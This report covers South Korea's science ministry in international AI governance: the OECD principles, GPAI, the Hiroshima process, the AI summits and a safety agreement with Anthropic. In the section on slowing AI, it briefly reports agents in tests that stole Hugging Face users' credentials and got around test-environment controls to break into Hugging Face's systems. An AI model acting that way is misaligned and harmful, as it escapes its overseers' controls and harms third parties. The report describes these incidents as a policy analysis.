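# South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT in International AI Governance

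## What part has South Korea's science ministry played in the OECD and G7 rules on AI?

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or MSIT, is the South Korean government department in charge of science, telecommunications and digital policy. It writes the country's AI policy and represents South Korea in most international meetings on AI. Governments rarely make law at these meetings and mostly agree on voluntary principles, codes of conduct and summit declarations. They meet in several overlapping forums: the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies), the G7 group of large industrial democracies, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, and a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. South Korea belongs to the OECD and APEC but not the G7, and it co-hosted the second AI summit with Britain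 in May 2024.

Three ministers have led MSIT since 2022: Lee Jong-ho, then Yoo Sang-im from 2024, then Bae Kyung-hoon from 2025. Bae, who also became deputy prime minister, came from industry. He worked as an engineer at Samsung Thales and SK Telecom and in 2021 became president of LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, according to *CV Kyunghoon BAE* (BMBWF, 2026) on the Austrian science ministry's website.

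MSIT shares AI diplomacy with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In April 2024 the two ministries launched an AI working group with the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea-US AI working group for ML and AI development* (2024). On 25 February 2025 the foreign ministry opened a temporary AI Diplomacy Division. According to the ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Launches AI Diplomacy Division* (2025), the division's tasks are to build AI partnerships with countries such as the United States, take part in talks at the UN, G20, G7, OECD and APEC, and work with other Korean agencies. That covers nearly every forum in which MSIT is active, and the foreign ministry also counted the Seoul summit among the events it had hosted.

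In practice, the kind of meeting seems to determine which ministry attends. MSIT goes where other governments send digital ministers, while the foreign ministry handles the OECD's yearly ministerial council. In a 2025 statement from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a vice foreign minister promised that the country would help form OECD norms on AI and other subjects as a vice-chair of the 2026 council. Since September 2025, a National AI Strategy Committee has also helped shape strategy. Its three-year plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) (Korea AI Action Plan), issued with MSIT in February 2026, has three policy pillars. One of them is a contribution to a global "AI basic society", in which everybody has access to the benefits of AI.

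### Why help to write rules that bind nobody?

The OECD issued its AI principles as a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, rather than a Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe such texts as political commitments that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024) presents the lack of legal force as an advantage, since governments with different legal systems can adapt the principles at their own pace.

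Voluntary texts matter mainly because legislators borrow from them. When the OECD released its AI principles, it pointed to its older privacy guidelines, which underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Similarly, by 2024 the European Union, Japan and the United States were all using the OECD's definition of an "AI system" (OECD, 2024).

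Foreign companies follow EU rules because they want to sell in the EU. South Korea has much less leverage of that sort, and its exporters must accept whatever definitions and duties the larger markets adopt. Helping to draft international rules is an easy way for a middle-sized country to influence those definitions early. The South Korean government gave roughly this reason in *Korea is leading an exemplary AI transition. Here's how*, a piece for the OECD's AI website. It argued that if countries regulate AI differently, markets fragment, trade suffers, and small firms face heavy compliance costs. Prestige is also a motive. In a May 2018 press release summarised by OpenGov Asia, MSIT said that the coming OECD text would be a "major standard" for AI investment and development, and that South Korea expected to help form later international norms by joining in the drafting.

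The weakness of such rules is equally clear, and South Koreans debate it at home. In August 2026, while Bae was still in office, The Korea Times ran the headline *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026).

### The making of the OECD AI Principles

The OECD began work on AI before a Korean led it, holding a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In 2017 Min Wonki, a Korean, became chair of its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where national officials negotiate the organisation's digital standards. Hwang writes in *Dr. Jang Yong-seok Appointed Chair of OECD Science and Technology Policy Committee* that Min held the post for two years and was the first Korean to chair an OECD committee. According to a University of Seoul biography from his time as committee chair, when he was a professor, Min had a long career in South Korea's telecommunications ministries, chaired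 an OECD telecommunications working party in 2003–04, and chaired the council of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, in 2015. He became a vice minister at MSIT while he held the OECD post.

The committee met in Paris on 16–18 May 2018, and You Young-min, then science minister, attended. The committee agreed to form an expert group, known as AIGO, to work out what principles on AI should cover, so that governments could negotiate a draft Recommendation in 2019. Min chaired that group too.

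AIGO had more than 50 members. OECD delegations and advisory committees nominated most of them, and the OECD invited a handful more, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an account by the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) after the first meeting in September 2018. The OECD's membership list includes officials from over 20 governments and people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI, trade unions and privacy groups. South Korea had three seats, and only the United States had as many. Min held one, and the other two went to the head of MSIT's multilateral cooperation division and a director at the National Information Society Agency.

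The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and submitted a proposal. Government delegates on the digital committee turned it into a draft Recommendation, consulted other parts of the OECD, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019. The 42 countries that signed up were the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

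The text has five principles for anyone who develops or runs AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- AI systems should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should have enough information to challenge its output.
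- AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifetimes.
- The organisations and individuals behind them should be accountable for how they work.

The five recommendations to governments are to invest in AI research, build shared resources such as data and computing infrastructure, make policy that lets trustworthy systems reach the market, prepare workers for change, and cooperate across borders.

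Within three weeks, trade and digital ministers of the G20, which includes non-OECD countries such as China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD text at a meeting in Japan on 8–9 June 2019, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* (2019). G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month.

The OECD has since revised the text twice. In November 2023 it rewrote the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI. Under broader changes that ministers made in May 2024, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and there is new wording on misinformation, environmental sustainability and the need for national rules to fit together. The principles then had 47 adherents, including the EU. Min's chairmanship had ended long before these revisions, and the OECD did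 not credit any individual country with the changes when it announced them.

### What could a chair shape?

The chair of an OECD body plans the agenda with the secretariat, decides when a dispute has gone on long enough, and looks for wording that every delegation can accept. This gives the chair real influence over pace and tone but little over content. The OECD works by consensus, so no chair can insert a clause that a large member opposes, and a chair who pushes national positions soon loses the trust that the job depends on. AIGO had even less authority. It was an informal group with the job of "developing a scoping proposal", in the words of the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), and the committee and then the OECD Council made the decisions.

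Min did not direct all of the group's detailed work either. A Mexican telecommunications commissioner and a Slovenian researcher moderated AIGO's subgroup on what AI is, and an American official and a researcher from the French institute Inria moderated its subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. No Korean led these subgroups, whose work was the most closely related to the Recommendation's definitions, the part that other governments have reused most.

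It is also unclear how much of Min's role can be credited to MSIT. *Ryu Geun-gwan, Commissioner of Statistics Korea, Elected as Chair* (Kwon), a Korean press report on another OECD committee, notes that its members elect people to such posts as individuals, whatever their nationality. If the digital committee works the same way, it chose a well-known telecommunications diplomat, whom MSIT later appointed vice minister. The ministry supplied two of the three Koreans in the group and gave its vice minister time for the work, but it did not win the chair as an institution.

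South Korean claims about the episode vary in strength. At a 2021 event that the Korean government paid for, Vice Minister Cho said the country had "played an important role" in developing the principles, including through the two chairs, according to the OECD's summary (2021). *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium* (Jo, 2020), which drew on MSIT, went further and said that Min "led the adoption" of the text. The Korean piece on the OECD's website instead attributes the contribution to South Korea's role as a vice-chair of the May 2019 ministerial meeting. That position was largely ceremonial. The ministers' statement, in the OECD's *Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development* (2019), confirms that South Korea shared it with Canada under a Slovak chair. None of these accounts identifies a sentence that South Korea proposed or kept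 out.

Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, took part in AIGO and was in Paris when the committee approved the draft. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, thanked Min for "extraordinary leadership and skill", and thanked two senior OECD officials in the same sentence. A participant's thanks are modest evidence, but they fit the timetable. The committee finished the text ten months after deciding to start, and trade unions, technology companies and more than 20 governments took part.

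*OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019), from the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, dates Japanese support for the OECD's AI studies to 2016, the year before Min became chair. Several governments helped, but South Korea's particular contribution was running the negotiation, and the published evidence suggests that Min ran it well. Nobody has shown that any of the principles' wording came from South Korea.

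South Korea has continued to take part in the OECD's AI work since then, but in a smaller role. In 2022 the OECD set up a permanent working party on AI governance, which has the same initials as the old expert group. Sangwon Ko of the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a policy research institute, has served as one of the working party's vice-chairs, according to a biography from the ITU.

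### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada set up the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020, a year after the OECD principles, to bring governments and experts together on practical projects. South Korea asked to join shortly before the launch and, with French and Canadian approval, became a founding member. According to Jo's report, MSIT said it wanted to lead international discussion of AI and raise the country's standing in the field. The OECD has hosted GPAI's secretariat, and GPAI takes the OECD principles as its starting point, so membership kept South Korea working with the same group of governments.

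South Korea and Singapore co-chair GPAI in 2026. Bae led its ministerial council with his Singaporean counterpart at the AI summit in New Delhi that February. Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, reported that the council has 44 participating countries and that ministers discussed GPAI's main work for the year and its experts' activities. Before the trip, The Korea Times (2026) reported that Bae's message would cover responsible use of AI, policy based on evidence gathered with the OECD, and the "AI basic society" of the national plan. Bae's role as a minister chairing the council has a higher profile than Min's did as a vice minister running an expert group, but Min's group had to deliver a text by a fixed date, while the council's reported agenda was a programme of work.

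### The Hiroshima AI Process from outside the G7

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, with the EU taking part. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme on generative AI. On 30 October 2023 they issued two voluntary documents for organisations that develop advanced AI, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, each with eleven points. Developers that follow the code agree to identify risks before release, watch for weaknesses afterwards, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft and attack, and help users recognise AI-generated content.

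In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring the code. After a trial that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, the OECD opened a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Developers use it to describe how they carry out the code's eleven actions, and the OECD publishes their answers. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, sets out these steps. In 2025 the group told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights.

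South Korea had no vote on any of these texts, but it belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process. Japan launched the group in Paris on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024). The official list in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) has 57 countries, including South Korea, and the EU. South Korea must have joined at the start, because it is not among the nine later entrants the Japanese ministry announced, three in that update and six in its *News & Updates*. The group had grown to 66 by March 2026, so membership is not a great distinction.

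Membership in the Friends Group also involves little drafting. The members first met in person in Tokyo on 27–28 February 2025. According to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they spent the first day on speeches, expert presentations and visits to the electronics company NEC and a national research institute. On the second day, governments presented their AI policies and exchanged views on risks and global governance. The Japanese ministry identified the participants only as officials of member countries and did not say who spoke for South Korea. A second Tokyo meeting in March 2026 ended with an action plan for the year.

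South Korea has also taken part as an invited guest. It attended the G7 digital ministers' meetings in 2025, when Canada held the presidency, and again in Paris on 29 May 2026, where Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong led its delegation. In a session for invited countries, he argued that governments should pursue innovation and trust together. He described South Korea's AI Basic Act (its general law on AI, in force since January 2026), its AI Safety Institute, its vouchers for small firms that adopt AI, and its work against online sexual exploitation of children. He also planned to meet the head of the French AI company Mistral. Digital Today's account of the visit, which comes from MSIT, gives no sign that G7 ministers changed anything in response to his speech. Two invitations in a row suggest that successive G7 hosts want to hear from South Korea, which most members of the Friends Group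 cannot claim.

South Korea could also support the process through its companies, but there is little evidence that it has. Seventeen organisations published the first reports under the framework in April 2025. Seven were Japanese: NEC, NTT, Fujitsu, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks. No Korean company was among them, not even LG AI Research, the laboratory that Bae had led. The only possibly Korean organisation was Fayston Preparatory School, which does not develop AI. By 4 May 2026 the number had risen to 25. CAIDP does not name the eight newcomers, so a Korean company may be among them. The official list of the Partners' Community, a companion group for companies and international organisations, had 26 names in October 2025 and did not include Samsung, LG or the internet company Naver.

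Being outside the G7 does not explain this, because Israel is also outside it and the Israeli developer AI21 was in the first group to report.

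## What did the ministry do at the Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi summits?

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, ministers from 28 countries met AI companies and researchers to discuss the dangers of the most advanced systems. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. France held the third in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. No treaty governs the series, and each host largely sets its own agenda. The name has changed with the agenda, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

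The summits' agenda started to widen at Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "inter-related goals" (UK Government, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024). The Bletchley Park summit had dealt mainly with safety, and the later hosts gave more time to innovation and inclusivity.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

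Lee Jong-ho led the South Korean delegation, and Samsung Electronics and Naver also attended. The fullest record of the delegation's work is a press release that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) issued the following week, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023). MSIT listed three achievements: learning about other governments' AI policies and presenting its own, speaking as co-host of the next summit, and holding bilateral meetings.

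The main policy the ministry presented was the Digital Bill of Rights, a South Korean charter from September 2023 with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. MSIT said that Yoon Suk Yeol, then president, who joined the leaders' session by video, presented the charter. According to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit*, Lee had already presented it on the first day, in a speech on how policymakers can reduce risks. Lee also called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, an idea Yoon also supported.

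Lee gave safety qualified support, saying governments should secure it "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology". In the bilateral meetings, the delegation argued more bluntly for minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry. This emphasis was unusual for the next host of a safety summit, though other governments shared some of it. The joint declaration also asked countries to consider rules that favour innovation.

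Lee's most distinctive proposal was to develop low-power AI chips to limit AI's energy use and carbon emissions. MSIT reported that many participants responded with interest and support, but did not name them.

The delegation held its bilateral meetings with the EU, Britain, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the UN and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. MSIT said the meetings produced commitments to cooperate on policy, but again it did not name a project. The delegation also asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, but Riyadh won later that month.

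In its press release on the Bletchley Park summit, MSIT did not mention the summit's main result, the Bletchley Declaration, or that China had joined it. In the declaration, South Korea, 27 other countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The ministry also exaggerated its own part, describing South Korea's role as significant because Lee gave opening and closing statements. A host would normally ask the next host to speak. The event Lee was announcing was also small then. At a briefing on 7 November, he described it as a video conference to review progress and prepare for the second full summit, in France, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*.

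The summit influenced South Korea more clearly than South Korea influenced the summit. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park, and Lee came home promising to study a safety-testing framework and a South Korean institute. The government opened the institute a year later.

### Paris, February 2025

Yoo Sang-im led the delegation to Paris, with Ko Hak-soo, the head of South Korea's privacy regulator. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* reported that Naver's chief executive and Samsung Electronics' chief technical officer planned to attend, and that the organisers had invited Bae Kyung-hoon, then the head of LG AI Research. Bae succeeded Yoo as minister five months later.

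On 10 February Yoo spoke in a session on the competitiveness and sustainability of AI, mostly about electricity. He said that AI systems worldwide already use about as much power as a whole country, and that some studies suggest their consumption could rise tenfold. Like Lee in 2023, he proposed low-power chips as a remedy. The Asia Business Daily's *Power Consumption May Increase Up to 10 Times with AI* adds that the government wanted to install such chips in the National AI Computing Center it was setting up with private companies.

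The theme suits South Korea because it turns an environmental problem into demand for something the country makes. Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD, also raised the theme, telling the same session that her company aimed to make its AI products 30 times more efficient within five years.

The Asia Business Daily's report raised a problem with this remedy, which economists call the Jevons paradox. When a technology becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. A chip that halves the energy needed for each answer saves no energy if lower prices lead people to ask for twice as many. Low-power chips would still reduce the energy used for any given amount of computing, but they do not cap total energy use, and Yoo does not seem to have proposed anything that would.

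Yoo also held talks with Lynn Parker of the White House science office, the EU's commissioner for technology and Singapore's digital minister. The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*, which draws on an MSIT announcement, lists the topics as joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. It reports no agreement from any of the meetings.

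### Did the Paris declaration carry forward Seoul's three values?

About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including South Korea, according to the French presidency's list of signatories. The signatories aimed to narrow digital divides by making AI more accessible; keep the technology open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; help innovation while avoiding concentrated markets; and make AI sustainable for people and the planet. They also announced projects including an incubator for AI in the public interest, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on jobs.

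The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Asia Business Daily wrote that both governments saw the text as regulatory, but Britain said it agreed with much of the declaration and refused because it was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. A British minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

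Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, doubted Britain's explanation for not signing, telling the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China did sign. South Korea and China therefore both signed a text that the United States, South Korea's main ally, and Britain, its co-host for the Seoul summit, had declined to sign.

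According to The Asia Business Daily, the Paris declaration contained concrete plans based on the Seoul summit's values of safety, innovation and inclusion. This is fair for inclusion, because the Seoul signatories had called for bridging "AI and digital divides between and within countries", which became a leading priority in Paris. The declaration also retained innovation, and its environmental theme had a precedent in Seoul, where leaders had asked for environmentally sustainable technology and infrastructure.

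The claim is much weaker on safety. In Seoul, leaders backed the creation of AI safety institutes, welcomed a statement on cooperation in safety science and noted safety commitments by companies that develop the most advanced AI. The Paris signatories treated safety mostly as something that earlier summits had dealt with. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' earlier commitments, but added no new ones on testing advanced models.

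The overlap on inclusion also does not prove that the French drafters took the idea from Seoul. The UN General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI for sustainable development in March 2024, and the Seoul leaders welcomed it.

South Korea has a better case on energy, which MSIT can reasonably say it was early to address. The Paris declaration described AI's energy use as a new subject for the summits, but Lee had raised it at Bletchley Park, and it came up again at the AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), adopted by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, covered "sustainable AI development". The Asia Business Daily put low-power chips in its headline, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. There is no evidence, however, that France put energy on its agenda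 because of South Korea.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Bae went to New Delhi as deputy prime minister, a higher rank than Lee or Yoo had held. Before leaving, he told The Korea Times that the summit was a chance to extend South Korea's "AI diplomacy" to the global south. On 19 February he told the other heads of delegation that AI should serve the common prosperity of humanity. He also presented South Korea's policies for spreading AI through the economy and its experience from the first weeks of the AI Basic Act, as IANS's *Science minister shares S. Korea's AI vision at India Impact Summit* (2026) reported.

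The next day he co-chaired the council of the Global Partnership on AI and met the Indian and Singaporean ministers. He also met Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. They discussed how to carry out a technology pact that South Korea and the United States had concluded around the 2025 APEC summit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (2026).

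South Korea endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did 89 other countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The signatories include the United States, Britain and China. The declaration probably drew wider support because it commits signatories to little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages, and the signatories mostly "take note of" platforms, charters and playbooks without promising to use them.

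The word "safety" does not occur. A section on "secure and trusted AI" covers security, technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. South Korea's energy theme does appear, in a passage on the importance of energy-efficient systems. But India had made energy efficiency one of the summit's seven pillars, so the passage is weak evidence of South Korean influence.

India's government also announced two voluntary commitments from AI companies, which Fortune (2026) counted among the summit's tangible results. MSIT's most tangible result came from a meeting on the sidelines.

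### The agreement with Anthropic

On 19 February Bae met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. They discussed how Claude Cowork, an AI agent Anthropic had released the month before, might affect industry, and how to cooperate on safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghun Holds Bilateral Meeting with Anthropic CEO* (2026). On 11 May MSIT held a follow-up roundtable with the company to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong attended with the head of the AI Safety Institute and a director from the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026).

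MSIT and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding in June. DigitalToday (2026) describes its contents:

- The AI Safety Institute and Anthropic will work together on safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents, including "red-team" tests, in which evaluators try to make a system misbehave.
- They will assess safety and misuse in Korean, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language.
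- The two sides will study how AI changes cyberattacks and defences, look for vulnerabilities in areas such as finance, and share information on threats.

MSIT presented the memorandum as a result of the New Delhi meeting. The dates fit, and the meeting may well have brought the memorandum forward, but some agreement would probably have come without the summit. Anthropic had other reasons to sign, since it was opening an office in Seoul that same week and its customers included Naver and companies in the Samsung and LG groups. Anthropic (2026) did not mention New Delhi in its announcement. South Korea's AI Safety Institute also signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI at about the same time, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026).

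Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American officials were reportedly alarmed that a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected links to China had received access to Mythos. Miami Herald's *Anthropic opens Seoul office amid U.S. AI restrictions*, citing WIRED, identifies the company as SK Telecom, which denies any such links. Neither MSIT nor Anthropic said that the memorandum would give the AI Safety Institute access to the suspended models. If the institute can test only weaker models, it will learn much less about the risks that prompted the summits.

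### What changed between the three summits?

South Korea's message changed less than the summits did. All three ministers promoted the country's semiconductors, although Bae emphasized chips and infrastructure in general more than low power consumption. Each also presented a domestic text as a model for others, first the Digital Bill of Rights and later the AI Basic Act.

MSIT put industry first from the beginning. In 2023 its delegation was already asking for minimal regulation. Its interest in new international institutions later faded. Lee wanted a UN body for AI, while Yoo and Bae focused on technology partnerships. Safety work continued and became more practical, but by 2026 it ran mainly through agreements with individual companies and had little to do with the declarations South Korea signed.

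### Should South Korea slow down?

The question became pressing on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and that progress should slow enough for safety research and testing to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were opposed or sceptical, according to ETNews' *[ET시론]AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), a column by Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University.

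Bae disagreed with his new partner within four days. He wrote on social media that South Korea could not afford to slow down, and that AI needed "speed responsibility" instead of speed control. *배경훈 부총리 "대한민국 AI 시계 늦추지 않겠다"…'속도책임' 제시* (김, 2026) reports his argument that a leading country can slow down and keep its lead, but a country that is still catching up falls further behind, and the gap could then spread from industry to national security. Bae accepted that the risks were serious. He wanted South Korea to speed up AI research and industrial use, with effective safeguards against deepfakes, cyberattacks, privacy violations and job losses developing as quickly as the technology.

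Fear of dependence on foreign AI is a large part of this. In July, five weeks after the American order to Anthropic, Bae warned that states would increasingly control frontier models almost like nuclear weapons. He asked what South Koreans would do if a foreign AI service suddenly stopped or became 100 times more expensive (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과*).

Many South Korean experts agree that slowing down alone would achieve little. Choi Byung-ho, also of Korea University, said in *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'…韓 "영향 제한적, 기회·장벽 공존* (안, 최 and 서, 2026) that the country's models were not yet capable of escaping control and doing serious damage. That is a good argument for today's models, but it would no longer apply if Bae succeeded in building frontier models, as he also wants to do. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the AI company Upstage, said at a National AI Strategy Committee seminar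 on 1 October that South Korea should acquire self-improving AI, the technology that worried Amodei, before it considers slowing down.

The case against Bae depends mostly on whether safeguards can keep up with AI development. Lee Jung-soo, chief executive of the language-data company Flitto, told 안 and colleagues' news site that testing had fallen far behind development because companies had put performance first. At the October seminar, Choi Dae-sun of Soongsil University argued that existing rules were not enough for frontier AI. The rules sort systems by high-impact uses and by computing power, and he said neither category captures models whose abilities are broad and hard to predict (서, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*). If he is right, South Korea does not yet have the safeguards that Bae's policy relies on.

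Some in South Korea's AI industry and universities prefer a compromise in which research continues at full speed and stricter safeguards start when a product is released (김, 2026, *AI 감속론에 복잡해진 한국 전략…속도조절도 '차등 적용'*). Two incidents in Lee Seong-yeop's column suggest that safeguards at release may come too late, since both happened during testing. In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test stole the login details of users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In July, several agents got around the controls of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

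Coordination is also a problem, because every country except the leader can say it is catching up, and if they all do, the leader has less reason to slow down. Bae's argument is strong against South Korea slowing down alone but weaker against a joint international slowdown, which the summits could discuss.

The strategy committee nevertheless sided with Bae at the October seminar. Ha Jung-woo, its standing vice chair, said South Korea needed safe frontier AI to achieve its aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers.

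### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Neither source mentions a South Korean role in the preparations, but the organisers are opening a series of preparatory events to governments, companies and researchers, so MSIT could still contribute.

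## How have the British and Korean ministries worked together to keep the summits going?

Britain announced on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit opened, that South Korea would host a summit in six months and France another in a year (The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits*, 2023). MSIT therefore had six months to prepare the South Korean summit with its British counterpart, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

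Participants at Bletchley Park wanted a summit every six months to keep up with the rapid appearance of new models, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The first summit had also left work unfinished. The British and American safety institutes were new, developers had made promises about safety, and a panel of experts was starting a two-part report on the science of advanced AI. Meeting again after six months instead of a full year gave them all a deadline, and the interim report came out in time for the Seoul summit.

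The summits kept to the six-month interval only once. Paris followed Seoul after nine months, New Delhi followed Paris after a year, and Geneva will follow New Delhi after 16 months.

### The Downing Street Accord and the Digital Partnership

At first it was unclear whether South Korea would host the second summit alone or jointly. News reports from Bletchley Park described South Korea as the host, while the Ministry of Science and ICT called the country both "host" and "co-host" in the same press release.

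Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, settled the question later that month, during Yoon's state visit to Britain. They signed *The Downing Street Accord*, a political document on defence, trade, energy and technology. In the passage on AI, the two governments said they would "endeavour to collaborate" on international governance, including through "co-hosting a mini, virtual Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit", but they did not promise any summits after that one.

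The leaders also welcomed a new Digital Partnership between DSIT and MSIT, which they wanted to use for joint AI research and policy sharing. The UK government's *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership* (2023) lists eleven areas of work: AI, cyber security, data, technology ecosystems, technical standards, competition in digital markets, telecommunications, global digital norms, internet governance, online safety and semiconductors. An MSIT vice minister and a DSIT minister chair the partnership's forum.

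This is a general technology agreement, and AI is one of its many subjects. The British outline does not mention the summits, and "global digital norms" is the area closest to them.

### Dividing the work of hosting

Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, held a video call that MSIT announced on 11 March 2024, about ten weeks before the Seoul summit. They discussed the summit's timing, format and programme, and reviewed progress on the safety institutes and the scientific report, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*.

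By April the short video conference had become a two-day event. *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), a UK government announcement, says that Sunak and Yoon would co-chair an online session for leaders on 21 May, and that Donelan and Lee would host digital ministers in Seoul the next day. Imran Shafi, DSIT's director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's AI adviser, led the British preparations. Lee said he was pleased that South Korea "takes the baton from the UK", though the UK was still co-hosting.

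The Korean side also had two organisers. MSIT ran the ministers' meeting with DSIT, while the foreign ministry held an AI Global Forum at the same place on the same day. CSIS noted that the two conferences had mostly the same participants. MSIT therefore shares credit for the event with DSIT, the foreign ministry and both leaders' offices.

Sceptics predicted in April that the Seoul summit would be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley Park. CSIS accepted that attendance and news coverage were down, but judged that the summit had kept up momentum. The series would probably have survived without the Seoul summit, since Britain had announced the French summit on the same day as the Korean one. The stronger argument for the joint effort is that it led to a permanent group of technical bodies.

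### From a statement in Seoul to a network of institutes

On 21 May 2024, leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU agreed on a short text about the science of AI safety. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

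The leaders listed ways their institutes might work together, such as exchanging information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and building tests and data sets. They introduced the list with "may include" and qualified several items with "where appropriate", so the statement did not require anyone to share anything.

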